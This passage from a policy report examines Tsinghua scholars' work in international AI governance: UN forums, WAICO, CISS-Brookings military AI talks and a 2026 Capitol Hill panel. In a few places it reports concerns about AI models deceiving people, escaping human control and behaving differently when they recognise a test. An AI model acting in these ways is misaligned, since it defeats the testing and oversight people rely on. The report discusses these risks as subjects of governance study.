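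At the event, Xue presented a draft index of national AI capacity covering 92 countries. The index combines a country's ability to develop and use AI with its ability to govern it. I-AIIG's *Tsinghua WAIC 2026 From Consensus to Action* (2026) reports that development is ahead of governance in many of these countries. Another Tsinghua dean, Zhu Xufeng, presented a framework for the risks of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. His framework was closer to the concerns of the IDAIS meetings, but it was one item in a programme that also covered AI in cars, finance and government services.

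### The United Nations University hub

UNU is the UN's academic institution, with 13 research institutes around the world. In April 2026 it opened a hub at I-AIIG called the UNU Hub on Promoting Ethical and Responsible Artificial Intelligence Development. A hub is a formal partnership in which a university does research and training on UN priorities. Tsinghua and UNU had prepared for it by signing a memorandum during an earlier visit by Marwala. Liang Zheng, I-AIIG's vice dean, and Jaimee Stuart, the acting head of research at UNU Macau, coordinate the hub.

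According to United Nations University (2026), the hub will study how to monitor AI risks, evaluate systems ethically and design governance frameworks, and will publish in a joint book series. It plans a dual master's degree and internships at UNU to prepare students for careers in international organisations. It will also hold forums and policy discussions. Much of this is for developing countries, whose officials and young leaders would receive training.

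The master's programme is still a plan, but it may turn out to matter most, because graduates who join UN agencies will know Tsinghua's staff and their approach to AI governance. UNU also has a hub on AI and finance in Shanghai and one on humanitarian technology at Lingnan University in Hong Kong, so having a hub does not give Tsinghua a unique status. In July 2026 UNU announced another, on AI skills for young people, with China Agricultural University and a branch of the technology company Tencent (United Nations University, *UNU Macau, China Agricultural University and Tencent SSV Announce UNU RISE-hub*, 2026).

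### A UNESCO prize

In November 2025, I-AIIG won one of the first UNESCO-Uzbekistan Beruniy Prizes for research on the ethics of AI. Uzbekistan's government initiated the prize, which goes to three laureates every two years. Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches Beruniy Prize to promote ethical AI innovation* reports that each laureate received $30,000 and that UNESCO honoured I-AIIG for promoting international cooperation and responsible AI policy. The other awards went to Virgílio Almeida, for work on democratic digital governance, and jointly to Susan Perry and Claudia Roda, who work on AI and young people's rights.

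Xue accepted the medal in Samarkand and said that people's choices about design and governance would determine how AI affects society. According to Tsinghua University, a Chinese education ministry official saw the prize as recognition of China's progress in AI and AI governance. The prize thus served Chinese diplomacy as well as I-AIIG. It is good evidence of the institute's standing at UNESCO, but UNESCO awarded it for ethics and cooperation rather than technical safety work.

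### The first Global Dialogue

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance originated in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that UN members adopted in September 2024. Its agenda includes safe and trustworthy AI, human rights, open-source development and the gap between countries that have AI and those that do not. The first full meeting took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. The next will be in New York in 2027.

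In March 2026, Xue took part in a consultation for the Dialogue. He welcomed a UN-led process with broad representation and asked countries to make their rules compatible. He also described risk governance and development as "mutually reinforcing dimensions of the same agenda", according to I-AIIG's *Professor Xue Lan Addresses UN Global Dialogue Consultation on AI Governance* (2026).

That view is more optimistic than the statements he had signed. The Beijing red lines and the 2024 *Science* paper both accept that safety may sometimes require a developer to stop. Xue may have adapted his message to the audience. Many UN members are more worried about being left without AI than about losing control of it, and would have had little interest in a call to slow down.

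#### The side event in Geneva

On the first day of the Dialogue, I-AIIG held an official side event with the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a Geneva think tank. Nearly 200 people attended. The 18 partner organisations included the UN Foundation, the office of Kenya's technology envoy and the UNU hub, which I-AIIG hosts.

The speakers came from several of the groups Tsinghua tries to bring together. They included Ressa and Song from the UN Scientific Panel; Stephen Clare, a lead writer of the International AI Safety Report; and Shen Jian, China's deputy permanent representative to the UN in Geneva. Russell called for internationally agreed limits on how AI systems may behave. Song argued that closer cooperation with companies could give scientists access to frontier systems, computing power and practical evidence.

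Xue made three proposals, as I-AIIG (2026) reported:

- **Protect the principles of international science.** Researchers should keep their work open and inclusive despite political tension, and nobody should exclude colleagues because of their nationality.
- **Create "safe zones" for cooperation.** Countries would keep working together in fields that benefit everyone, such as AI safety, even when they compete in others.
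- **Invest more in joint work.** Governments and institutions would pay for research partnerships, exchanges and shared knowledge, particularly to help developing countries.

The safe zones are the most useful of these for relations between China and the United States, because the two countries can create them without first settling their wider disputes. The idea resembles the shared safety research in the Singapore Consensus. But Xue did not explain who would decide what belongs in a safe zone. A test of whether a model can attack a power grid is safety research, but its results also show an attacker what the model can do. American officials who restrict technology exports to China would want to know where the zone ends before agreeing to it.

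He also wanted national AI safety research institutions to work together more closely. That would give CnAISDA a clearer purpose.

The panel released its preliminary report at the Dialogue and concluded that AI's capabilities are advancing faster than the world can measure or govern them. According to IISD, an organisation that reports on UN negotiations, Guterres named safety, red lines, capacity and transparency as his four priorities. Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue had signed the red lines call ten months earlier, but there is no evidence that Guterres took the idea from Tsinghua. Participants in the Dialogue also stressed cooperation based on science, the theme of the I-AIIG event, but this idea is rarely controversial at UN meetings.

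#### The New York session

On 23 September 2026, during the General Assembly's high-level week, I-AIIG helped organise a two-hour session in New York called "Governing AI in the Real World". I-AIIG's partners were UNU's policy research centre, which provided the room, and the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI.

I-AIIG called it an "official" session of Digital@UNGA, a programme of events on digital policy, but ITU's *Affiliate Sessions* describes these events as independently organised. It lists roughly a hundred of them, including a reception by Meta and a session on courts and AI in Iraq. Other organisers also sought an audience interested in AI risk. The next evening, AI Safety Connect, which had been a partner in Geneva, held an event at UN headquarters on preparing for AI crises, co-hosted by the missions of Canada, Estonia and Kenya.

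### Why Beijing prefers the UN

Tsinghua's work fits Chinese foreign policy, which favours the UN as the main place to discuss AI governance, as does CnAISDA's founding document. China has practical reasons for this. It was not in the 2024 network of safety institutes, but it has a seat in every UN body open to all states. Most members of these bodies are developing countries, and many want affordable AI, training and infrastructure, which China can offer.

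A forum about inclusion and capacity is therefore useful to Beijing even if its participants never mention Chinese policy. The academic work can still be sincere, since Xue studied how governments manage technology long before the current diplomacy, and developing countries do need help with AI. But Beijing's interest in such forums gives I-AIIG a reason to present development and safety as complementary and to say less about cases where they conflict.

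### A new organisation in Shanghai

China has created a body outside the UN, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang proposed at WAIC in July 2025. Foreign minister Wang Yi signed the founding agreement for China a year later. The agreement establishes WAICO as an independent organisation that upholds the purposes of the UN Charter and promotes AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

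China's legislature ratified the agreement in November 2026. By then the foreign ministry cited 38 founding members instead of the original 29, according to Mchunu's (2026) blog post *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization*, which quotes a ministry briefing. The ministry also said China would now work to get the organisation running, so WAICO has little work of its own to judge so far.

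#### Xue's case that it complements the UN

In an interview with the party newspaper *People's Daily*, translated by Pekingnology, Xue called the idea that WAICO would replace part of the UN "a complete misconception". He argued that the two have different strengths. The UN has 193 members, and a country that refuses to carry out a UN measure faces moral condemnation. But many decisions still need someone to carry them out, and he thinks WAICO can do this with the countries that choose to join.

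This argument has some merit. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, conceded in Geneva that the UN "is always the sum of 193 member states". A smaller group can act without waiting for all of them. Xi has offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, and these courses do not require a General Assembly vote.

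Guterres does not seem to regard WAICO as a threat. He attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of an AI governance initiative Xi proposed in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Two days later, UN agencies took part in I-AIIG's forum in the same city. Their presence supports Xue's account, but Guterres also has reasons to be polite, since he wants China's support for the UN.

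#### The worry about a rival forum

Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) interpreted WAICO as a sign that Beijing wants to lead global AI standards and infrastructure. WAICO could compete with the UN without trying to replace it. The Global Dialogue meets for two days a year, whereas WAICO will have a permanent headquarters in Shanghai. If its staff write standards, train regulators and advise on which systems to buy, members may adopt Chinese practice before the UN has agreed on anything. Other countries could respond with their own standards, causing the fragmentation that Xue warned about in March.

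The weak point in Xue's argument is that the UN has not yet agreed on much for WAICO to carry out. The UN has set up a panel and a dialogue but has not adopted a common safety standard for frontier AI. WAICO would have to define good practice itself, and China is its founder, host and technically strongest known member. The organisation would complement the UN if it mainly offered training and infrastructure, which the foreign ministry emphasised in November. It would be more of a rival if it began to certify AI systems or set safety rules.

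Xue is not a neutral judge of this, since he advises the Chinese government and praised Xi's "vision and foresight" in the same interview. He also named loss of control as the most worrying risk from AI and thought that perhaps only China and the United States had the resources to build the most advanced models. The United States is not among WAICO's known founding members. WAICO could help Ethiopia or Laos use AI safely, but it can do little about loss of control unless the United States takes part.

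CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026) also presents WAICO favourably, as a stronger voice for developing countries. Representation is a fair concern, since people in these countries will live with the results of decisions made in a few American and Chinese companies. How much say they get will depend on how WAICO makes decisions and who pays for its work, because a larger membership does not by itself give them much.

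### Convening compared with a seat

A member of the UN Scientific Panel helps write an assessment that goes to all member states. If Song or Wang thinks a draft understates a risk, he can argue for a change before publication, whereas Xue can only comment from outside or try to persuade a member. A seat is the more direct way to persuade governments that loss of control is a real danger, because officials can cite the panel's findings as the UN's own scientific advice.

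An organiser has other advantages. I-AIIG can choose the subject, invite the speakers and put a Chinese diplomat in the same room as Russell and a lead writer of the International AI Safety Report. Panel members serve for three years, while I-AIIG has held its forum since 2020 and can keep inviting people after they change jobs. It is also freer to promote Chinese ideas openly than a panel member, who is supposed to be impartial.

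The results of these events are harder to find. Most accounts come from Tsinghua or its partners, and they report broad agreement on cooperation but no government decisions. The best evidence of access is that Ressa and Song spoke at I-AIIG's event on the day the panel's preliminary report came out, though the report's text was already finished by then.

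## Talks with American security experts

CISS and the Brookings Institution have held unofficial talks on AI and national security since October 2019, completing 14 rounds by June 2026. The IDAIS scientists mostly discuss AI systems that escape control or help criminals, while this group discusses how armed forces might use AI. Its members agreed that humans should make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed the same principle in November 2024. The group had reported on its work to both governments, but there is no public evidence that this work led to the leaders' agreement.

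### How the dialogue began

Participants give different accounts of how the talks began. Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025) is the transcript of an online event at which members of both teams described their work. Xiao Qian traced the talks to July 2019, when CISS ran a session on AI at the World Peace Forum, Tsinghua's annual security conference. Brookings staff then asked Fu Ying whether the two institutions could start a dialogue. Chris Meserole, who helped launch it at Brookings, dated it to about 2018. Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining magnate whose Minderoo Foundation has helped pay for the talks, mentioned a conversation with "a very senior leader". Xiao and Zhu (2024), in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, credit Fu and John Allen, a retired Marine Corps general who was then president of Brookings.

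Fu and Allen led the two sides at first. By early 2025 Colin Kahl, who had been under secretary of defense for policy in the Biden administration, was leading the American delegation. The other main funder was the Berggruen Institute, which later hosted the IDAIS meeting in Venice.

Meserole said the organisers were worried about an arms race. If each country builds military AI because it sees the other doing so, and neither knows the other's intentions, they can end up in a conflict neither wanted. He also thought norms on nuclear weapons had started between the two superpowers and then spread, and hoped norms on AI might do the same.

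The teams met in Beijing in October 2019 and in Munich in February 2020, then moved online because of the pandemic. Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Co-Hosts US-China Artificial Intelligence Dialogue on Security Round V* (2021) reports that more than 20 people took part in the fifth round. The teams met in Munich again for the ninth round in February 2024. Xiao and Zhu write that the teams kept up two rounds a year even when relations between the governments were at their worst.

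The teams kept everything confidential for the first year. Fu and Allen then published a pair of essays, *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (2020), and CISS presented the first results at I-AIIG's annual forum the next day. *CISS Organizes Thematic Session on AI and International Security* (Tsinghua CISS, 2020) lists Fu as honorary dean of I-AIIG at the time, which probably explains why Zhang Ya-Qin named her as one of its heads that month.

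### Memos and war games

In the early rounds, the two teams exchanged memos before meeting. Meserole thought the most useful ones were about "failure modes", the ways an AI system can go wrong. If Chinese experts describe these failures accurately in a memo, it is harder for Americans to argue that safeguards are pointless because China will skip them. But the memo shows only what the experts know, and the Chinese military may still decide to take the risk.

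Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs war games at the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, wrote short scenarios for the Chinese and American teams to discuss. The scenarios included the accidental use of an AI-enabled weapon, disinformation and the use of AI in nuclear decisions. According to Xiao and Zhu, others concerned autonomous systems in space and the deep ocean, and large models that advise commanders in battle. Schneider did not reveal which country had caused an accident, so that nobody had to defend their own side. The teams sometimes wrote the scenarios themselves, and their choices showed what each team considered most dangerous.

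When the teams met in person, Schneider could put Chinese and American players on the same side in a war game. The players faced a conventional war in which a mistake by an AI system might escalate the fighting. Lu Chuanying, a Shanghai scholar and non-resident fellow at CISS, concluded from the games that AI gives commanders better information faster but adds uncertainty that can lead to escalation. Lu said almost everyone wanted to keep a human in the loop.

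The players probably learned a good deal about each other from these games. The games are weaker evidence of what would happen in a crisis, because scholars who have known each other for years may be more cautious than officers who think an attack has begun.

### The glossary

The teams soon found that they used the same words differently. If two governments agreed to restrict "autonomous weapons", for example, a government that counted only weapons nobody could switch off could keep most of what it had. In 2022, the five recognised nuclear powers had published a glossary of nuclear terms after ten years of difficult discussions. Xiao said this encouraged the teams to write their own.

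According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, published in April 2024, the teams discussed the first six entries at the Munich meeting that February:

- weapons systems
- unmanned systems
- autonomy and automation
- autonomous weapons systems
- lethality
- human-machine interaction

The experts compared the definitions that Chinese and American government agencies had already published, rather than trying to write one shared definition of each term. Xiao and Zhu reported "consensus on 25 terms" the same month, but said that the two sides still disagreed about how to distinguish autonomy from intelligence. The consensus was therefore probably about what each side means by a term rather than what both should mean. Dong Ting, a CISS fellow who joined the terminology group in 2023, described its work similarly. When the group discussed "meaningful human control", it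 also tried to find out how each country's technology and security culture had shaped that country's view.

The teams published a glossary in August 2024, and CISS counted three reports on terminology by June 2026. Comparing terms can stop negotiators from mistaking a disagreement for an agreement, though it cannot settle the disagreement.

One disagreement was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that equals or surpasses human cognitive abilities. Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China centre, had the impression that the Chinese participants were more doubtful that it would arrive soon, or at all. Dong explained this partly by saying that Chinese thought treats intelligence as something people accumulate through experience and never complete. Dong also pointed out that many Chinese companies concentrate on practical applications. This explanation does not fit everyone at Tsinghua,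 since Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin had by then signed warnings about AI systems that could escape human control. It may describe security scholars better than computer scientists.

### What the teams agreed on

The first three rounds covered targets that AI-enabled weapons should never attack, human oversight, limits on training data, and the role China and the United States should play in writing international norms. Fu argued in 2020 that a total ban on weapons that select and kill people by themselves was unachievable, and that existing international law was a better place to start. The Chinese team proposed grading weapons on a five-level scale from semi-automated to fully automated, to clarify how much a human had to do at each level.

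Both teams agreed that AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law, which requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from soldiers and avoid excessive harm. They also agreed that these weapons should operate under "appropriate human oversight or control" and that the talks should continue. "Appropriate" is vague enough that a commander who approves each shot and one who approves a whole operation in advance could both claim to meet the standard.

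According to Brookings, by April 2024 the teams shared an understanding that humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons and take responsibility for it. Neither of the 2020 essays had included a joint position on nuclear weapons.

### The Geneva talks of May 2024

Biden and Xi agreed to open an official channel on AI when they met in California in November 2023. There had been rumours of a concrete agreement on AI, but CNAS's *A Blueprint for a Functional China-US Working Group on AI* (2024) notes that the meeting ended without one. Chinese and American officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue* (Xu and Sun, 2024) says they discussed their approaches to AI risk, particularly the safety of advanced systems. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) reports that they made no concrete decisions and issued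 no joint statement.

Xiao and Zhu write that both think tanks invited official observers to the unofficial talks, sent summary reports to government departments and told them about the project's progress. Officials could therefore learn the experts' views before meeting each other. Brookings says the teams worked discreetly partly to help the two governments gain the confidence to talk directly. But both accounts come from participants, and neither names an official who used the reports or a decision the reports changed.

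The two dialogues also covered different subjects. CISS and Brookings had spent most of their time on weapons, while the Geneva meeting was mainly about advanced AI in general. Xiao and Zhu had expected this, writing in April 2024 that broad questions of AI governance would be easier to put on the official agenda than military AI. The unofficial talks may have made an official meeting seem less risky, but they seem to have provided little of its content.

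Sun Chenghao, a CISS fellow, and Xu Yanzi thought that unofficial AI talks had too many foreign policy and military specialists and too few scientists and people from industry. They argued that the talks could therefore concentrate on geopolitics and neglect technical safety. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) makes a similar point about the official talks, citing the stalled Geneva meeting as a reason to send senior officials and technical experts together.

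### Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons

In November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the most concrete result of official US-China talks on AI up to that point, and the CISS-Brookings group had already accepted the same principle.

Kahl told the January 2025 event that the group was proud that the presidents had endorsed the principle, but he did not claim that its work had caused the endorsement. Forrest, who had helped to pay for the project, said that the progress on human control "came from the publication of a common glossary". That is hard to believe as it stands, because the glossary compared definitions and the principle does not depend on their finer points.

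People outside the group also had the idea. In Axios' *What U.S.–China cooperation on AI could look like*, published in February 2024, Matt Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, suggested that the two countries commit to keeping nuclear weapons under human control. He thought this would be "not a huge sacrifice" but would have symbolic value. If an outside expert could see that the pledge would require little and be useful, officials could have seen it too. In April 2024, Xiao and Zhu also thought official talks on military AI were unlikely in the near future, so at least these two members of the CISS team do not seem to have known that an agreement was coming.

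It is still plausible that the group had some influence. Chinese experts with government contacts had accepted the principle, and the two think tanks had been reporting to their governments. This could have shown officials on each side that the other was unlikely to refuse. Kahl also had recent experience at the top of the Pentagon. But nobody has published a memo, a draft or an official's recollection showing that the group helped.

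The agreement is also narrower than it sounds. Sun, writing in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), thought a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications was unrealistic. A military could let AI analyse radar data or recommend a response and still leave the final decision to a person. If that person had only a few minutes and no other source of information, human control might mean little.

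Sun therefore wants the two countries to divide nuclear operations into steps and work out where AI is dangerous in each. They could also ask Britain, France and Russia to adopt the principle, and perhaps extend it to other powerful strategic weapons. Verification is the obstacle to all of this, because neither military wants to show the other how its nuclear command system works.

### The decision of May 2026

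The official dialogue did not resume for more than two years after Geneva. According to Sun, China and the United States said after their leaders met in Busan in 2025 that they would continue to cooperate on AI. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue.

Before that summit, Xiao had written an essay for the CISS collection calling for AI safety to be on the agenda. She was most concerned about cyberattacks and biological misuse, and recommended better communication about major AI incidents. The American side already had similar concerns. Hass and Chan report in *Can the US and China cooperate on AI* that the US Treasury, which prepared Trump's trip, had signalled that the leaders would discuss "security and threats from nonstate actors". Xiao and the Treasury may both have drawn on the same public discussion of AI-enabled hacking. The essay is evidence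 that a Tsinghua scholar supported the dialogue, but not that she persuaded either government to start it.

### Xiao's proposed agenda

On 31 August 2026, a few weeks before the first official exchange, Xiao published a more detailed plan in the American magazine Foreign Policy. CISS reposted it in September. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), she borrowed three categories of risk from the International AI Safety Report:

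- **Misuse by non-state actors.** Xiao would start here. The governments would agree on ways to reduce AI-enabled cyber incidents that affect critical infrastructure, and identify types of infrastructure that deserve special protection. They would also explore a voluntary "negative list" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. Biological misuse, deepfakes and fraud would be further subjects.
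- **Malfunctions of frontier systems.** A joint technical group would meet regularly to compare methods of testing, reporting incidents and deciding when a model is ready for release.
- **Systemic risks.** These include harm to children and the effects of AI on jobs and education. Xiao thought they might be the least politically sensitive subjects and an easy way for the governments to show goodwill.

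She also proposed that each government name emergency contacts for serious AI incidents. A faulty system might attack a foreign network without anyone ordering it, and the victim would have little time to find out whether the attack was deliberate. A telephone call could help, as long as the person who answers knows what happened and the caller believes them.

The negative list is the least clear of these ideas. Xiao put it under misuse by non-state actors, but criminals would not follow a voluntary list. It would mainly restrain governments, whose own hackers might want to use AI in ways the list prohibits. Governments would also have to know when someone had broken it, and AI does not make it easier to establish who carried out an attack. At the Brookings event in 2025, Lu said the main weakness of earlier rules for cyberspace was that states could not verify each other's behaviour and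 ended up exchanging accusations.

### Is the obstacle political?

Xiao argued that the main obstacles to the dialogue were "less technical than political". Experts at IDAIS and in Track II talks were already discussing many of the technical questions, she wrote, but distrust between the governments limited what anyone could do with the answers. She criticised the United States for wanting to discuss shared risks while expanding sanctions and export controls. She also criticised Beijing for not publicly explaining what it wanted from the dialogue and for letting Americans shape much of the agenda.

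Her remedies were political too. She wanted both governments to avoid new restrictions just before a meeting and to stop treating every advance in AI as part of a contest. Scientists would need safe places to meet, online or in third countries, without fearing that attending would make later travel harder. That fear is reasonable given American objections to Chinese scholars.

Politics explains much of the delay since 2024, but experts can also discuss a technical problem for years without solving it. According to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Sheehan named two unsolved problems that the countries could work on together at a Brookings discussion in October 2026: how to evaluate the risk of losing control of AI, and how to test systems that behave differently when they recognise a test. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, thought that the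 countries lacked the data for anything like arms control. Better relations would make it easier to share data, but researchers would still have to work out how to measure these risks.

MacCarthy and Schonander also disagree with Xiao about export controls. They want to keep the controls out of the dialogue entirely, so that a dispute over chips does not stop a conversation about cyberattacks. Xiao did not ask to negotiate export controls, but she wanted governments to hold off on new controls before a meeting. An American official could see that as a concession in return for talks that should benefit both countries anyway.

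### The dialogue since September 2026

Chinese and American officials held the first AI exchange under the Trump administration in September 2026, during a round of trade talks in the United States. Xi made a state visit to Washington later that month. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), the two countries agreed to hold the next round in November and to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents.

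The channel closely resembles the emergency contacts that Xiao had recommended four weeks earlier. Before the May summit, she had also called for better communication about incidents, so the idea predates August. There is no documented connection between her recommendation and the channel. Other experts wanted something similar, and neither government has publicly credited her.

The two governments use different names for the dialogue. The Americans call it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Chinese officials still say "artificial intelligence". The difference may be harmless, but an agreement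 limited to superintelligence in the usual sense would cover almost nothing that either country uses today. The CISS-Brookings glossary was meant to prevent this kind of confusion.

In November, before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a dialogue in which the United States and China would share testing methods and create a direct alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The leaders met on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

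The Chinese account of the meeting does not mention such an agreement. In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi calls more generally for AI to remain under human control. If Bessent is right, the principle now extends beyond nuclear weapons, as Sun had hoped. It would still be weaker than the 2020 position of the CISS-Brookings teams, who wanted human oversight of the weapons themselves, not only of the decision to start an operation.

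Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres. Xiao had advised against exactly this. Trump and Xi still discussed AI, but it is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. Gilad Abiri suggested what the countries should discuss next in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a Caixin article of 24 November whose caption still gave November as the planned date.

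#### Tsinghua scholars and the official delegation

No public evidence shows that anyone from Tsinghua joined or formally advised the Chinese delegation. The Chinese commerce ministry's statement on the September exchange, in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), names no delegates, so it does not rule this out.

The setting may have made it less likely, because the September exchange was part of the trade consultations, which the commerce ministry reports on, while Fu and Xiao both built their careers in the foreign ministry. Tsinghua's scholars would be more useful in a more technical dialogue. If the governments set up the working group on testing that Xiao proposed, China would need people who can evaluate frontier models, and some of them work at IIIS.

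## The Capitol Hill panel of April 2026

On 29 April 2026, about two weeks before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing, Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel at the US Capitol on the existential risks of AI. Xue Lan and Zeng Yi took part by video from China, and Xue proposed "safe zones" in which the two countries could cooperate on AI safety. Most of the Tsinghua scholars' talks with Americans had been private, but anyone could watch this one live. The treasury secretary, members of Congress and the Washington Post's editorial board criticised Sanders for the panel.

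### The event

Sanders, an independent from Vermont who sits with the Democrats, also invited Max Tegmark of MIT, founder of the Future of Life Institute, and David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal. The panel lasted about 75 minutes, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026). For the Chinese speakers it was 7 a.m. on 30 April, the date I-AIIG gives in its reports. The audience at the Capitol was mostly congressional staff and progressive activists, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*.

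Sanders began by quoting well-known researchers, including Andrew Yao, who had warned that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". Sanders said the Senate had not seriously discussed the threat. Tegmark thought the risk of civilisation ending was probably much higher than 20 percent if companies continued without regulation, and Krueger put it above 50 percent if nobody acted. Both thought people could still prevent this.

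### Why international efforts fall short

Sanders asked Xue whether countries had come together on AI as they had on nuclear war and pandemics. Xue answered that they had tried, but "not enough and not very effective", according to Pekingnology's transcript. He mentioned the AI summits, the UN's panel and dialogue, and regional and bilateral efforts, which he thought were too fragmented.

He gave three reasons. The risks are uncertain, so people cannot foresee all of them. Technology changes faster than regulation, which he called the "pacing problem". Geopolitical rivalry makes it hard for the leading AI countries to design safeguards together. Research can reduce the uncertainty and governments can learn to write rules faster, but neither would do much about the rivalry. Xue later proposed safe zones to address it.

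### How China regulates AI

Xue described Chinese regulation as "agile" and "adaptive". Agile regulators act quickly and accept that their first rules will have gaps to fix later. They also work with companies to find risks instead of playing "cat and mouse", and keep heavy penalties mainly for clear dangers to the public.

He used "adaptive" to mean that China learns by doing and did not try to write one comprehensive AI law. It started with general principles from the national expert committee he chairs. Laws on personal information, data security and cybersecurity followed, then rules for particular technologies, such as the measures on generative AI. He also cited companies' voluntary safety commitments and conceded that the system still had weaknesses.

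This outline is fair but favourable. Xue did not mention that China's generative AI rules mainly target politically sensitive content, or that nobody can enforce the companies' commitments, and no one on the panel asked about either point. When Sanders brought up children, Xue spoke generally about rules for online information, while Zeng described new measures from ten ministries that limit how closely human-like AI services may interact with children.

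### The "race" and the safe zones

Xue called the idea of an AI race between the United States and China an "inaccurate narrative". He said many of the leading companies are American or Chinese, but a disruptive innovation could change that. He thought the real race was a global one to build the best model that is also safe and reliable.

This was his least convincing argument. The two governments can be competing now even if companies elsewhere catch up one day. Xue also weakened the point in his *People's Daily* interview about WAICO, when he said that perhaps only China and the United States had the resources to build the most advanced models. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) reject the race from an American point of view as not worth running. Their objection is better because it does not depend on a third country catching up.

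Xue accepted that the rivalry exists and proposed looking for "safe zones and areas" where both countries have something to gain. He argued that safety is one such area because "if one country is not safe, all of us are not safe". Scientists from both countries could develop safety standards, technology and protocols together. He also wanted the two countries to help poorer ones, since a world in which a few countries and companies held the most powerful tools would be "frightening".

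The argument is strongest for harm that crosses borders. If a Chinese system escaped human control or helped someone make a pathogen, Americans would be in danger too, and vice versa. The argument is weaker for a faulty product that harms only its users. Xue did not say where the zones would end, and he left this open again in Geneva in July.

### The spoken and published answers

I-AIIG published its own text of Xue's answers two weeks later, in *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026). The text has the same structure as his spoken answers but differs in several places.

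| Subject | Spoken, in Pekingnology's transcript | Published by I-AIIG on 13 May |
|---|---|---|
| AI as a transformative change | People must learn "how to cope with" it | People must learn "how to embrace" it |
| Heavy punishment | Avoid it "when it may not work" | Avoid it "when nudge may work" |
| Company commitments | "We organized" the companies that signed | Leading companies signed; no organiser named |
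| Cooperation with the United States | "Safe zones" for standards, technology and protocols | No "safe zones", but adds "protocols for emergencies" |
| Last question | Sanders asks the panel about lessons from history, and Xue adds to Zeng's answer | Sanders asks Xue directly about geopolitical rivalry |
| Children | Xue answers a question | Left out |

The published text is probably based on notes that Xue prepared, since it includes a question that Sanders did not ask at the event. "Nudge" makes more sense than the spoken wording, so Pekingnology may have misheard Xue. The missing "we" matters because it was Xue's only suggestion that his own group had organised the companies' commitments.

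I-AIIG's earlier summary, *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), is less reliable. It credits Xue with proposing mutual recognition of standards, interoperability protocols and shared systems for monitoring risks. These would be sensible contents for a safe zone, but they are not in the transcript or in the text I-AIIG published a week later. The summary also describes a "joint warning" from the scholars, but in the transcript four people answer questions separately and do not agree on any text.

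### Where Xue was more guarded than Zeng

Zeng said that without scientific evidence of how to keep people safe, it was "really dangerous" to continue developing AI in the current way. He thought a completely safe AI might be impossible, and compared this to Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing's discovery that no general method can settle some mathematical questions. The comparison is loose, because their results do not rule out proving that a particular system lacks a particular fault. His institute had found 94 classes of AI safety threat, all with parallels in human behaviour, so he called AI "a mirror". Zeng was more hopeful than Krueger about the distant future and imagined a "super altruistic" superintelligence living alongside people.

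Xue spoke of "AI risks" and how to govern them, but did not mention extinction, superintelligence or loss of control. Broadband Breakfast reported that all four panellists thought the best-known warnings were not overstated, but Sanders put that question only to the three panellists other than Xue.

Xue had supported stronger language elsewhere. Zeng mentioned Xue, Tegmark and himself in connection with the 2025 statement on superintelligence, which suggests that Xue signed it too. Xue may have been careful in Washington partly because he advises the Chinese government and listeners could take his words as official. That cannot be the whole explanation, because he named loss of control as the most worrying risk in his interview with the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. In Washington, he was also answering a question from Sanders about policy.

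### The objection to their state posts

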